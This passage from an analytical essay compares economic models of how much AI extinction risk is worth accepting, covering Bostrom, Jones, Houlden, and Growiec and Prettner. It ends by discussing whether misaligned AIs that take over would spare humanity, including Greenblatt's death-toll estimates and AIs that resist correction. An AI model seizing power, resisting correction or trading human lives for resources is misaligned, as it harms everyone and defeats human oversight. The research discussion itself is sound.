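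Bostrom repeats the exercise with a bounded function and gets waits between those for linear preferences and those for γ = 0.15. The ceiling on the value of life makes little difference here because value reaches 63 per cent of it only at about 250 discounted years. The prize is 65, so the curve is nearly straight over the range that matters. The effect of a ceiling depends on how soon a person comes near it. Applied to 40 and 1,400 certain years without discounting, Bostrom's function gives a break-even risk of 85 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for the function that levels off after a few decades.

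### Where the curvature comes from

Bostrom takes his values of γ from health economics, where researchers measure a treatment's benefit in quality-adjusted life-years, which count a year in poor health as a fraction of a healthy one. When researchers fit a power of T to people's choices, the exponent is typically between 0.65 and 0.85, and γ is 1 minus the exponent. Bostrom does not tie his middle exponent, 0.74, to one study, but the blog Healthcare Economist attributes an exponent of about 0.75 to the economist Han Bleichrodt.

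The evidence that returns diminish at all is fairly good. According to Bleichrodt and Pinto (2005), tests typically find that people dislike gambles over how long they will live. In *Towards a better QALY model*, Abellán-Perpiñán, Pinto-Prades and colleagues (2006) asked people to value 43 chronic health states and used the answers to predict their choices between lives in which health changes. A power function predicted these choices clearly better than a linear or exponential one. In the online survey behind *Quality-Adjusted Life-Years without Constant Proportionality*, 5,367 people chose between longer lives with health problems and shorter lives without them, and their answers also supported a power function.

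A power function, however, implies that people would give up the same proportion of their remaining years for a given improvement in health, no matter how many years they have left. Someone who would give up 2 of her last 10 years to be cured of an illness would also give up 280 of 1,400. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) describes the evidence for this pattern as mixed. If the pattern is doubtful for lives of ordinary length, it is a weak guide to lives of a thousand years, which nobody has experienced.

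In a rough calculation, the break-even risk depends heavily on the extrapolation. Suppose γ = 0.26 is right for anyone with up to 80 years left. The break-even risk would be 40 per cent if all later years were worth nothing, 83 per cent if γ rose to 0.9 after the eightieth year, and 93 per cent if γ stayed at 0.26. More than half of the 93 per cent therefore comes from years beyond the eightieth, about which the health studies provide very little evidence.

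Discounting makes Bostrom's use of the curve easier to justify, because he applies it to 18 and 65 years instead of 40 and 1,400. But people who were asked about a longer life may have valued the later years less partly because those years were far away. If so, a model with both a discount rate and a curve from these studies counts the same impatience twice.

Bostrom's coin toss is another reason to doubt the value of 0.26. At that value, people would refuse a 50 per cent risk of death in exchange for doubling their remaining life, but they would accept any risk below 40 per cent, which is hard to believe of most people. Someone who would accept at most a 10 per cent risk has a γ of about 0.85, and her break-even risk for the 1,400 years is about 42 per cent.

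Häggström guesses that most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk for a thousand-year life, which would require a γ of about 0.997. Diminishing returns are probably the wrong explanation for such a refusal. People may doubt that they would get the thousand years, or they may care about their children and the survival of the world, which a utility function based only on their own years of life leaves out.

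### A fortune measured in stars

No comparable studies exist for cosmic resources, so any curve for them is guesswork. But each person's share is easy to estimate. If 8.2 billion people divided 10²⁰ stars equally, each would get about 12 billion. If each star could support ten billion people, one share could keep about 10²⁰ people alive, making it worth about 10²⁰ times subsistence, the amount that sustains one person.

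Suppose the value of wealth grows with its logarithm, so that every tenfold increase adds the same amount, and suppose for now that death is exactly as bad as living on bare subsistence. Twenty tenfold steps separate the fortune from death. Losing 99 per cent of it means going down two steps, which is as bad as a 10 per cent risk of death. In general, keeping only a fraction f of wealth W is as bad as a risk of death of

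p = ln(1/f) / ln W.

The next table compares this with linear preferences and with a bounded function, W/(W + 10), which reaches half its upper limit at ten times subsistence.

| Loss from the fortune | Equivalent risk of death, linear | Logarithmic | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 1 per cent | 0.02 per cent | about 1 in 10²¹ |
| 99 per cent | 99 per cent | 10 per cent | about 1 in 10¹⁷ |
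| All but one part in 10¹⁰ | almost 100 per cent | 50 per cent | about 1 in a billion |

The person in the last row still has ten billion times what she needs to live. She has lost practically everything if her preferences are linear, and practically nothing if they are bounded. Logarithmic preferences fall in between, and for small losses they are much closer to indifference. Under them, a 1 per cent loss is as bad as the risk of death that a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country faces over about four months.

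Waiting ten years puts only about one part in 500 million of the endowment out of reach. Under the logarithmic function, that loss is as bad as two seconds of the same 20-year-old's ordinary risk of death, and under linear preferences it is as bad as about 90 seconds. So under any of these preferences, the galaxies lost during a ten-year wait give people now alive almost no reason to hurry, and the case for speed has to rest on the people who die during the wait.

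### How bad is death?

The logarithmic figures depend on the assumption that death is as bad as bare subsistence. Economists call this choice the zero point, and the shape of the curve does not determine it.

Everyday choices suggest that the assumption understates how bad death is. Someone who now lives on 100 times subsistence is two tenfold steps above death, so losing half her wealth would be as bad for her as a 15 per cent risk of dying. If she would actually accept at most a 1 per cent risk to avoid that loss, death must be about 48 steps below the cosmic fortune instead of 20.

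| Death is as bad as | Risk equivalent to losing 1 per cent | To losing 99 per cent | To losing all but one part in 10¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living on a million times subsistence | 0.03 per cent | 14 per cent | 71 per cent |
| Living on bare subsistence | 0.02 per cent | 10 per cent | 50 per cent |
| Her everyday caution implies | 0.009 per cent | 4 per cent | 21 per cent |
| Having nothing at all | zero | zero | zero |

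The first row describes someone so used to wealth that she would rather die than live on less than a million times subsistence. The last row treats death as equivalent to having no wealth at all. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so she would accept any loss of wealth that left her something rather than take any risk of death.

The zero point, the level of wealth from which value is counted, matters less for linear preferences because the difference between subsistence and nothing is trivial compared with 10²⁰. With logarithmic preferences, most of the value of a fortune comes from its first few multiples, so the result depends heavily on the zero point. Any single figure for how much cosmic wealth a life is worth therefore depends on a choice of zero point, even if it is unstated.

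### Caution about death, indifference to galaxies

The same person could also face the opposite gamble. She lives on 100 times subsistence, and a launch would either kill her or give her the whole fortune. Assuming for now that only wealth matters to her, how much risk of death should she accept?

| Preference over resources | Break-even risk for gaining the fortune | Risk equivalent to losing 1 per cent of it |
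|---|---|---|
| Linear | almost 100 per cent | 1 per cent |
| Logarithmic, death like bare subsistence | 90 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| Logarithmic, death as her everyday caution implies | 37 per cent | 0.009 per cent |
| Bounded | 10 per cent | about 1 in 10²¹ |

A person whose preferences are linear in wealth should risk her life for a vast fortune at almost any odds, and once she had it, she should mind losing even a small part. If her preferences are bounded instead, she already has nine-tenths of what wealth could add to a life at subsistence, so she should protect her life carefully and hardly care how many galaxies go to waste.

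Quickly diminishing returns have two opposite effects on how dangerous a person judges AI to be. They give her more reason to fear a launch that might kill her, but less reason to fear one that leaves her alive and comfortable while most of the universe goes to someone else.

In the choice between speed and safety, both effects favour waiting, though the first is weaker than one might expect because people also die during the wait. In the earlier example, a government can halve a 10 per cent risk of death by delaying launch for ten years. At the present death rate of 0.75 per cent a year, launching now gives people now alive slightly more expected life. Launching now is still slightly better at γ = 0.26, with the curve applied to each person's own remaining years. Waiting becomes better once γ exceeds about 0.57, and at γ = 0.9 it is better by about 6 per cent.

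Someone can also value every extra year of life equally but want only a limited amount of resources. In the choice between now and never, she would accept a risk of up to 97 per cent to gain the 1,400 years, even if she spent them with an ordinary house and garden. So even if people have little use for cosmic wealth, it does not follow that they should refuse to gamble on a longer life.

### Could more resources mean more life?

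The two goods may not be separate. Extra money seems to do little for Bill Gates today, but Bostrom thought in 2003 that future resources might make larger minds and longer lives possible, and that the returns on those resources need not fall sharply.

If he is right, the logarithm understates the loss. If a mind runs on energy, and twice the energy gives it twice as many years of experience, then extra resources lose value only as fast as extra years do. At γ = 0.26, losing 1 per cent of the fortune is as bad as a 0.74 per cent risk of death, about 34 times the logarithmic figure. Even at γ = 0.9, the same loss is as bad as a 0.1 per cent risk.

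Bostrom's claim that even a small chance of an immensely long life could be worth a great deal also depends on curvature. With linear preferences, a 1 per cent chance of a billion years is worth 250,000 times as much as 40 certain years. At γ = 0.26 it is worth about 3,000 times as much, and at γ = 0.5 about 50 times. But at γ = 0.9 it is worth only about a twentieth as much as the 40 years, and on the bounded function less than a fiftieth. His claim holds under the mild curvature that health economists report, provided that their curve still applies at a billion years.

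Bostrom's 2003 argument is in some tension with his 2026 paper, which justifies its curve by what most people's current preferences may be like. A person who cannot imagine wanting a second galaxy today might want it badly once she had a mind that could use it. Losing the galaxy is trivial if her present wishes count, but may be serious if those of her later self do. But after a billion years of growth, her later self might have so little in common with her that she had no more personal reason to provide for it than for a stranger. Someone who accepts that has a reason for diminishing returns even if every year would be wonderful for whoever lived it.

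When people have to decide now, their present preferences seem the better guide to how much risk they have reason to accept. But those preferences are a poor basis for giving resources away permanently, because people who later found a use for the resources could not get them back.

### If seventy years are enough

The strongest form of diminishing returns is the view that a person has had a full life by about 70. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and distinguishes it from the "fair innings" view in medical ethics, which holds that everyone has a claim to a normal lifespan. If people normally lived to 500, a fair innings would presumably be 500 years, but a full cup would still be about 70.

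The full cup view also differs from giving priority to the worse off. Bostrom compares two reasons for giving a hundred dollars to a poor person rather than a rich one. The poor person may benefit more from the money, or may have a stronger claim to an equal benefit. The full cup view is about the size of the benefit, and it implies that a year of life after seventy does a person little good, whatever anyone else has.

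If years after 70 count for nothing, the young lose most of their reason to gamble on launching AI. A 30-year-old can already expect to live 36 of the 40 years before she turns 70. After a successful launch, with the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, she could expect about 39.4 of them. She would therefore break even at about a 9 per cent risk of dying from the launch. Bostrom points out that a better life could still tempt her, and if each year became twice as good, the break-even risk would rise to 54 per cent.

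The strict version is flawed because it implies that old people have almost nothing at stake. Under it, a healthy 75-year-old who dies tomorrow loses nothing, which few 75-year-olds would accept.

Diminishing returns justify real caution only if the later years are worth almost nothing. If each year after 70 is worth a tenth as much as an earlier one, the 30-year-old's break-even risk rises from 9 per cent to about 79 per cent, because there are more than 1,300 such years. If each is worth a hundredth as much, the break-even risk is still about 32 per cent.

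Researchers in the study of elderly hospital patients that Bostrom cites against this view also found that relatives and others who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how reluctant the patients were to give up time for better health. When the researchers asked the surviving patients again a year later, the patients were willing to give up even less time. Bostrom also asks why further years should stop mattering to someone who has her health and youth back, and whose friends and family can also expect to live on.

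This is a good reply to the claim that seventy years are enough for anyone. It does not rule out wanting a much longer life before further years add little. Someone might want 500 healthy years with her family and find that the next 900 added little. If she valued each of those 500 years equally and later years not at all, her break-even risk for giving up 40 certain years would still be 92 per cent.

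## What do economic models say about trading growth for extinction risk?

Economists have long studied how much money people want in return for a risk of death. Some have used that evidence to ask how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. Their models apply the curvature γ to consumption, which is a person's yearly spending on goods and services. They don't apply it to extra years of life, which keep their full value apart from a discount for time.

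### How long to run a dangerous machine

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides how long to run an AI. Each year of running it raises everyone's consumption at a rate g, but also brings a probability δ that it kills everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that people are still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the model simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which survivors enjoy the higher consumption for ever. The planner chooses T to maximise

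e^(−δT) × N × u(c₀e^(gT)) / ρ,

where N is the number of people, u(c) is the value of living for a year at consumption c, and ρ is the discount rate. Death has a value of zero. N and ρ multiply every option equally, so the best T is the same whether the planner cares a great deal about the future or hardly at all.

Jones compares the growth with the risk by measuring the value of a year of life in years of consumption:

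v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c),

where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption. The planner should run the AI until v(c) reaches g/δ.

In American estimates, the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about 10 million dollars, or 250,000 dollars per year of life. That is about six times average annual consumption, which is about 40,000 dollars. If γ is 1 or more, this multiple rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from an extra dollar.

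Jones values a year of life using u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), which becomes ū + ln c when γ = 1. He sets today's consumption to 1 and chooses the constant ū so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption (v = 6). If the AI produces growth of 10 per cent a year at a yearly extinction risk of 1 per cent, the planner stops using it when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

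| γ | Value of a year of life, v(c) | Consumption at the stopping point | Years of running | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 + ln c | 55 times today's | 40 | 33 per cent |
| 2 | 7c − 1 | 1.57 times today's | 4.5 | 4 per cent |
| 3 | 6.5c² − 0.5 | 1.27 times today's | 2.4 | 2 per cent |

The planner stops when v(c) reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, ln c has to rise by 4, a 55-fold increase in consumption, with a one in three chance that everyone dies before then. At γ = 2, consumption has to rise by only 57 per cent, and at γ = 3 by 27 per cent.

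The yearly risk matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent, g/δ is 5, which is below 6, so the planner never starts the AI at any of these curvatures. Jones calls the two risk figures "completely made up".

People with different incomes would also disagree. At γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, someone with half the average American's consumption would want to run the AI for about 11 years, at a total risk of 11 per cent, while someone with twice the average would not want to start it.

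### A ceiling on what wealth can add

In a second model, the planner either adopts AI permanently or never does. Adoption brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10 per cent a year or becomes infinite at once, an extreme case that economists call a singularity. Jones also considers an AI that halves mortality. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that the planner would accept.

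| γ | 10 per cent growth | Infinite consumption | 10 per cent growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35 per cent | 93 per cent | 57 per cent | 95 per cent |
| 2 | 4.9 per cent | 7.1 per cent | 29 per cent | 30 per cent |
| 3 | 1.9 per cent | 2.6 per cent | 26.5 per cent | 26.9 per cent |

At γ = 2, even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If consumption would otherwise stay at today's level, the planner would accept a risk of at most one in seven, or 14 per cent, for infinite wealth. Ordinary growth of 2 per cent would eventually bring the value of a year close to 7 anyway. After discounting, that growth provides half of the possible gain, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1 per cent.

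Utility has an upper limit only when γ is above 1. If γ is 1 or lower, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and gives it as a reason to prefer values above 1.

### Longer lives escape the ceiling

Halving mortality changes how much extinction risk is worth accepting far more than infinite wealth does, because longer life is the same kind of good as survival. Someone so rich that more money would barely improve their life still gains a full year from living one year longer.

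At γ = 2, the discounted value of the future is proportional to 7/r − 1/(r + g), where g is the growth rate and r is the discount rate plus the death rate minus the birth rate. Without AI, r and g are both 0.02, which gives a value of 325. Growth of 10 per cent raises this to 342, so the planner accepts a risk of up to 1 − 325/342, or 4.9 per cent. If mortality also halves, r falls to 0.015, the value rises to 458, and the acceptable risk becomes 29 per cent. Halving mortality alone would justify a risk of about 26 per cent. With 10 per cent growth and the yearly mortality of 0.07 per cent that Bostrom assumes, the limit would be about 50 per cent.

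The formula also shows that the exception depends on whose welfare counts. On the person-affecting view, the planner can ignore births, and a lower death rate clearly benefits people now alive. On the total view, the exception depends on whether longer lives lead to a larger population. If the birth rate fell by as much as the death rate, r would stay at 0.02 and the acceptable risk would return to 4.9 per cent. This could well happen in a civilisation that had filled its available space, where each extra century of one person's life would replace a century of someone else's.

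Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster for ever. When he reduces the discount rate until r is close to zero, the planner at γ = 2 accepts a 91 per cent risk of extinction in return for infinite wealth and half the mortality. Without the change in mortality, the planner accepts only 3 per cent. Jones checks the 91 per cent result with a simpler case, in which the number of births each year stays the same and AI doubles lifespans, so the population also doubles. A utilitarian who does not discount the future would then accept a risk of up to 50 per cent. Like Bostrom's 97 per cent, these limits apply only if the choice is between developing AI now and never developing it.

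### Adding a pause

Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay AI until further work can no longer reduce the danger, but leaves this possibility out of his model. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma'* (2024), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum about Jones's paper, adds it and also allows the economy to grow by 2 per cent a year while the AI is off.

Adding ordinary growth to the model, with no other change, makes the planner more cautious. With logarithmic utility, the best time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. (Jones's 40 years becomes 37 in Houlden's model, which uses yearly steps.) The time falls because the AI now adds only 8 percentage points of growth, and an accident would also destroy the growth that people would have had without it. At γ = 2 and ordinary discount rates, the best time falls from 4.5 years to zero. Including ordinary growth makes only a modest difference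 if AI raises growth to 30 per cent.

Houlden then considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent, and assumes 30 per cent growth once the AI is running. The pause helps only if γ is low and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls to 0.9 per cent. At best it raises the value of the future by about 3 per cent, and otherwise it reduces that value slightly.

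In Houlden's model, a pause helps least when people are most cautious, because the planner can switch the AI off at any time. By Jones's rule, a planner with γ = 2 would run this AI for only about five years, at a total risk of 5 per cent. A pause that cuts each year's risk by 5 per cent would therefore lower the total by only about a quarter of a percentage point. If nobody could switch the AI off, a cautious planner would gain much more from making it safer first.

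For longer pauses, Houlden assumes that the yearly risk falls by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. At the 10 per cent rate, a 5-year pause reduces the yearly risk from 1 per cent to 0.6 per cent, and a 13-year pause reduces it to 0.27 per cent. In his original results, a pause was best only when returns diminished slowly or the discount rate was low. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code. In the corrected version, some pause is best in cases where the original table showed none. Houlden warns against taking the numbers literally.

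Jones's second model, in which adoption is permanent, can also include a delay. If the government can halve a 10 per cent risk by waiting ten years, and AI brings 10 per cent growth and halves mortality, the best choice depends on γ. At γ = 2 the acceptable risk is 29 per cent, so launching now is clearly better than never launching, but waiting ten years is about 0.1 per cent better than launching now. With logarithmic utility, launching now is better by 5 per cent, and at γ = 3 waiting is better by a little under 1 per cent.

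### A much stricter planner

Growiec and Prettner (2026; first released in 2025) reach far more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. (P(doom) is an informal name for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) They study AI that can do all human work, and argue that very fast growth would require people to hand it the main decisions, because slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back.

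They break the danger into four probabilities: that such AI arrives (p₁), that it takes over (p₂), that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃), and that it starts with good goals but later resists correction (p₄). The probability of disaster is then

p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If all four are 50 per cent, it comes to about 19 per cent.

Disaster can come in several ways. The AI may pursue a goal other than human welfare and use up the energy people need. It may pursue a measure of human welfare that leaves out something essential, such as fresh water, or includes something deadly, such as an addictive new drug. The side effects of rapid growth may build up until they kill everyone. The AI may also stop working after people have forgotten how to live without it.

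The central case has γ = 1.5, a discount rate of 3 per cent, and growth that rises from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year. The planner's limits depend on how the danger arrives:

- If extinction would come immediately, the planner accepts a probability of up to 0.28 per cent.
- If an AI that resists correction would kill everyone after 50 years, the planner accepts up to a 1.2 per cent chance of this, on top of a 0.003 per cent chance of immediate extinction.
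- If extinction is certain but comes later, it must be at least 196 years away.
- If the yearly risk keeps rising with the logarithm of consumption, the planner rejects AI unless the effect is practically zero.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), the planner accepts up to a 45 per cent risk of immediate extinction. At γ = 2, the planner accepts a risk of only about one in 87,000, and at γ = 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certainty.

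Jones's planner also becomes cautious above γ = 1, but much less so than Growiec and Prettner's. Much of the difference comes from the level of consumption at which life is no better than death. Growiec and Prettner use a utility function without Jones's adjustable constant, and their results imply that this level is about 1/47,000 of today's consumption, or roughly a dollar a year for the average American. At γ = 1.5, people today would already be within half a per cent of the highest possible welfare, so no amount of growth could justify a risk above half a per cent.

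The next table shows what happens if a year of life is instead worth six years of consumption, as Jones assumes, with everything else in their central case unchanged.

| γ | Value of a year of life implied by Growiec and Prettner, in years of consumption | Risk they accept | Risk accepted if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45 per cent | 59 per cent |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28 per cent | 16 per cent |
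| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001 per cent | 8 per cent |

People do not value a year of life at 430 years of consumption, so the limit of 0.28 per cent looks much too strict for the benefits in the model. The limit also leaves out the benefit of longer life. Growiec and Prettner argue that AI could reduce other dangers only slightly, because humanity's risk of extinction from other causes is small. But the benefit in Jones's model comes from reducing ordinary deaths, which are far more common.

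### How much to spend on safety

If AI is coming anyway, a society can pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans faced a mortality risk of about 0.3 per cent and gave up about 4 per cent of GDP in response. If a life is valued at 10 million dollars, removing a 1 per cent risk of death is worth 100,000 dollars per person, which is more than annual GDP per person (about 85,000 dollars).

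In Jones's baseline model, the risk of extinction at the end of ten years is 1 per cent. Spending on mitigation can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Counting only the welfare of people now alive, Jones finds that they should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year, which would reduce the risk to 0.67 per cent. If they also care about one future generation as large as the present one, the optimal spending rises to 29.5 per cent of GDP a year.

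Because nobody knows how well safety spending works, Jones also runs 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level of spending averages 8.1 per cent of GDP across the runs. It is zero in a third of them, because the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it.

The baseline result appears too high on the paper's own assumptions. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years costs about 134,000 dollars per person. It lowers the risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which is worth only about 33,000 dollars at 10 million dollars a life. The March 2025 draft seems to mix its units, measuring income by the decade but the value of life in years of consumption. With both in the same units, people who care only about themselves should spend nothing on a 1 per cent risk and start spending once the risk exceeds about 2.4 per cent. The simulations use the same equations,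 so their average is probably too high as well.

Large spending can still be justified if the risk is higher or people care about future generations. Jones cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the existential risk from AI at 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. At 5 per cent risk, optimal spending in the corrected model is about 8 per cent of GDP a year. Even at 1 per cent risk, spending about 5 per cent of GDP would be justified if people cared about one future generation.

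Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption people would give up every year, for ever, to remove the danger entirely. With logarithmic utility and 30 per cent annual growth, people would give up 87.5 per cent to avoid a 10 per cent chance of immediate extinction. At that growth rate, they would always be living at the standard the economy could have provided only seven years earlier. The calculation does not show whether any amount of money could buy complete safety.

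### The people who come later

At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a year of life a century from now counts for 5 per cent as much as one today. This is why the planner in *The Economics of p(doom)* can accept certain extinction after 196 years. With logarithmic utility, 42 years of rapid growth are enough to make up for the end of humanity. Someone who holds the total view would reject both trades.

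Growiec and Prettner also try a lower discount rate of 0.2 per cent, which gives the future more weight. At γ = 1.5, the acceptable risk of immediate extinction falls from 0.28 to 0.08 per cent. With logarithmic utility, the acceptable risk rises from 45 to 88 per cent, because the benefits of faster growth keep increasing for ever. So a lower discount rate favours caution only if extra wealth eventually stops mattering much, or if the planner can wait for a safer launch.

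Another difficulty is that Jones's planner considers a 10 per cent chance of extinction as bad as the certain death of 10 per cent of the population. Jones notes that many people would consider extinction worse. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain how concern for descendants leads people to value the two risks differently. Suppose each person has a 1 per cent chance of dying each year, and humanity has a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction. A selfish person has a reason to discount next year by about 1.1 per cent, since either event would kill her. A family that replaces everyone who dies should discount it by only 0.1 per cent, because births make up for individual deaths but not for extinction.

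The paradox in the title is that a higher risk of extinction makes even such a family more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing extinction later. This applies to dangers that persist whatever people do, since an investment that removes the danger also removes that reason for impatience.

### One curve for every income

All these models use a single value of γ at every level of wealth, from poverty to unlimited abundance. Jones adjusts the constant ū so that values of 1, 2 and 3 all match what Americans now pay to avoid a risk of death. But these values give different results for people far richer than anyone today. After a 55-fold rise in consumption, a year of life would be worth 10 years of consumption at γ = 1 (logarithmic utility) and about 380 at γ = 2.

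The steeper of these curves have implausible implications for poor people. With Jones's constant, γ = 2 implies that life is worse than death for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about 5,700 dollars a year. At γ = 3, the threshold is about 11,000 dollars. Billions of people live on less and clearly want to go on living. Growiec and Prettner avoid this result by setting the threshold near a dollar a year, but then greatly overstate how much people today would pay for another year of life. It is hard to fit both facts with a constant γ above 1. A γ that changes with income could fit both, but it would leave open how fast returns diminish beyond today's highest incomes, and the answer depends mostly on that.

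Jones presents his models as a way to see what the decision depends on, and declines to say whether society should stop AI. Growiec and Prettner prefer γ = 1.5 because most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. They urge caution, though, because γ describes both how much people dislike uneven income over time and how much extinction risk they would accept, and these attitudes may be largely unrelated. They suggest that later models use a separate number for each. They also point out that a few political leaders and company heads may make the decision, and that these people seem unusually willing to take risks.

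## If AIs take over but people survive, how much has been lost?

In nearly all the models so far, an AI catastrophe kills everyone. But AIs could also take power and leave people alive, perhaps in comfort, with control of almost none of the universe.

### Why sparing people might be cheap

Vladimir Nesov's *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that a mature superintelligence would need only slight goodwill to look after humans. Species die out when they are expensive to preserve, and farm animals suffer because people profit from them. A mature superintelligence would need nothing from humans, so it would have no reason to make their lives worse, and looking after them would take a trivial share of its resources. Nesov suggests that most people would not let a civilisation of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no resources. He thinks AIs could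 acquire enough goodwill from training on human writing, or from attempts at alignment that mostly fail.

The same slight goodwill would not make AIs give away galaxies. Good medicine and good government mostly require knowledge, which a superintelligence has plenty of, but matter will always be scarce. Nesov gives humanity about a 2 per cent chance of getting a significant part of the roughly 4 billion reachable galaxies. He gives a 20 per cent chance to extinction and perhaps 1 per cent to futures that AIs warp against people's wishes. That leaves a chance of more than three-quarters that humanity survives with only a tiny share of the galaxies.

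AIs would give up very little by sparing people, according to estimates by Ryan Greenblatt and Paul Christiano. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Greenblatt guesses that keeping people physically alive would slow the AIs' industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. At Ord's rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion of the cosmic endowment. Keeping people only as uploads, or digital copies of their brains, might take a trillionth of all resources. Christiano made a similar estimate in a comment on Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He observed that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about 100 dollars a year, and that people spend far more on helping strangers, protecting the environment and many other causes.

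These shares are tiny, but one part in 60 billion of 10²⁰ stars is about 1.7 billion stars. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that counts each killing as a loss of 1 unit and its own use of a star as a gain of 1,000. Killing everyone would count as a loss of about 8 billion units, the same as losing 8 million stars. The commenter thinks this AI would slow down to spare humanity. But at Ord's rate, 8 million stars move out of reach in about three and a half hours, so this AI would kill people if sparing them took a month.

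Nesov's argument therefore requires the AI to care a little about humans and also either to value each additional star less than the last or to set aside a fixed share of its resources for minor causes, as people do. Human survival could depend on how quickly the value the AI places on additional resources falls as it gains more.

### Three objections to Nesov

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that no superintelligence would spare people merely because doing so would take few resources. The Earth intercepts about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the sun's light. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is $77, and Arnault will not send you $77. People might not be able to buy the sunlight by working for the AIs, either. Trade helps both sides only while both exist, and the AIs could probably produce more with the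 sunlight than humans could, so they might replace people as cars replaced horses.

A commenter put the billionaire analogy to Nesov, who replied that billionaires do give money away. Nesov argued that they can't solve every problem of a given kind, but that humanity is a single conspicuous cause and saving it would take few resources. The commenter had already mentioned that Jeff Bezos raised Apollo 11's engines from the sea floor and gave them to a museum, but concluded from this that recipients don't choose such gifts.

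Yudkowsky says he meant the analogy only to refute the idea that AIs will leave people alone because the solar system is large. Keeping everyone alive would take an AI only about 800 gigawatts (100 watts per person), which is less than the sunlight that reaches Earth. He and Nesov agree that the outcome depends on whether the AI cares about people at all.

Another objection is that AIs might want the Earth's materials at once, even if they could easily spare people in the long run. Nesov accepts that the goodwill has to take effect while there is still someone to save, but he suggests that the AIs could scan everyone, use the planet, and rebuild or upload people later. Whether this answers the objection depends on what people count as survival. Someone who thinks an upload is only a copy would say that a person whose body is scanned and disposed of has died.

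Others doubt that AIs trained on human data would behave better than humans, who have wiped out other species and mistreated indigenous peoples. Nesov answers that most of these harms came from conflict over something valuable or happened because avoiding them took effort or resources, and that neither would apply to a superintelligence with an overwhelming advantage. Another commenter adds that people devote some effort to endangered species, and that a similar share of the AIs' resources would keep humanity alive. These replies are reasonable for the distant future but weaker for the years of the takeover, when AIs may still be competing for land and energy.

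Nesov hopes that the first human-level AIs will see that a superintelligence could endanger them too, and will halt its development until they know how to control it. Whatever eventually took charge would then be more likely to share their values, including any concern they have for humans. A commenter finds this implausible and expects such AIs to push for faster progress, because nothing guarantees that they will want to preserve their values. There is little evidence for either view.

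### How many people would die

Greenblatt gives the most detailed estimate of deaths in a takeover, which he defines as misaligned AIs seizing effectively all power. He guesses that the expected death toll would be about half of the people alive at the time, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He counts as dead anyone whom AIs upload or drastically alter against their will.

He expects industrial expansion to be the largest cause of extinction. AIs that built factories as fast as possible might boil the oceans or dismantle the planet. He thinks it 85 per cent likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and about 20 per cent likely that such a motive would fail to save people. It could fail because the AIs were impatient, were racing one another, or neglected such a minor goal. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives a roughly 70 per cent chance that the AIs have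 a slight motive to keep people alive and that it is enough. He arrives at these figures after allowing for stronger motives and slower expansion.

| Cause of death | Chance of mass death or expected share killed | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25 per cent chance that a large share die | 15 per cent |
| AIs that want people dead or drastically altered | 8 per cent chance that many die | 4 per cent |
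| The takeover itself, including failed attempts | about 25 per cent of people, on average | 5 per cent |

The last row assumes that industrial expansion has not already killed everyone. Together, the causes give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die, which adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of people who die.

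Greenblatt calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative topic, and the total depends heavily on an estimated 85 per cent chance that AIs would care even a little. The commenter who imagined the AI counting stars puts that chance at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. With that figure, the chance that slight goodwill saves people falls from about 70 per cent to between 8 and 12 per cent.

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt first gave a 50 per cent chance that AIs would kill over 99 per cent of people after a takeover, and a two-thirds chance that they would then kill everyone. He later lowered the 50 per cent estimate to about 20 per cent.

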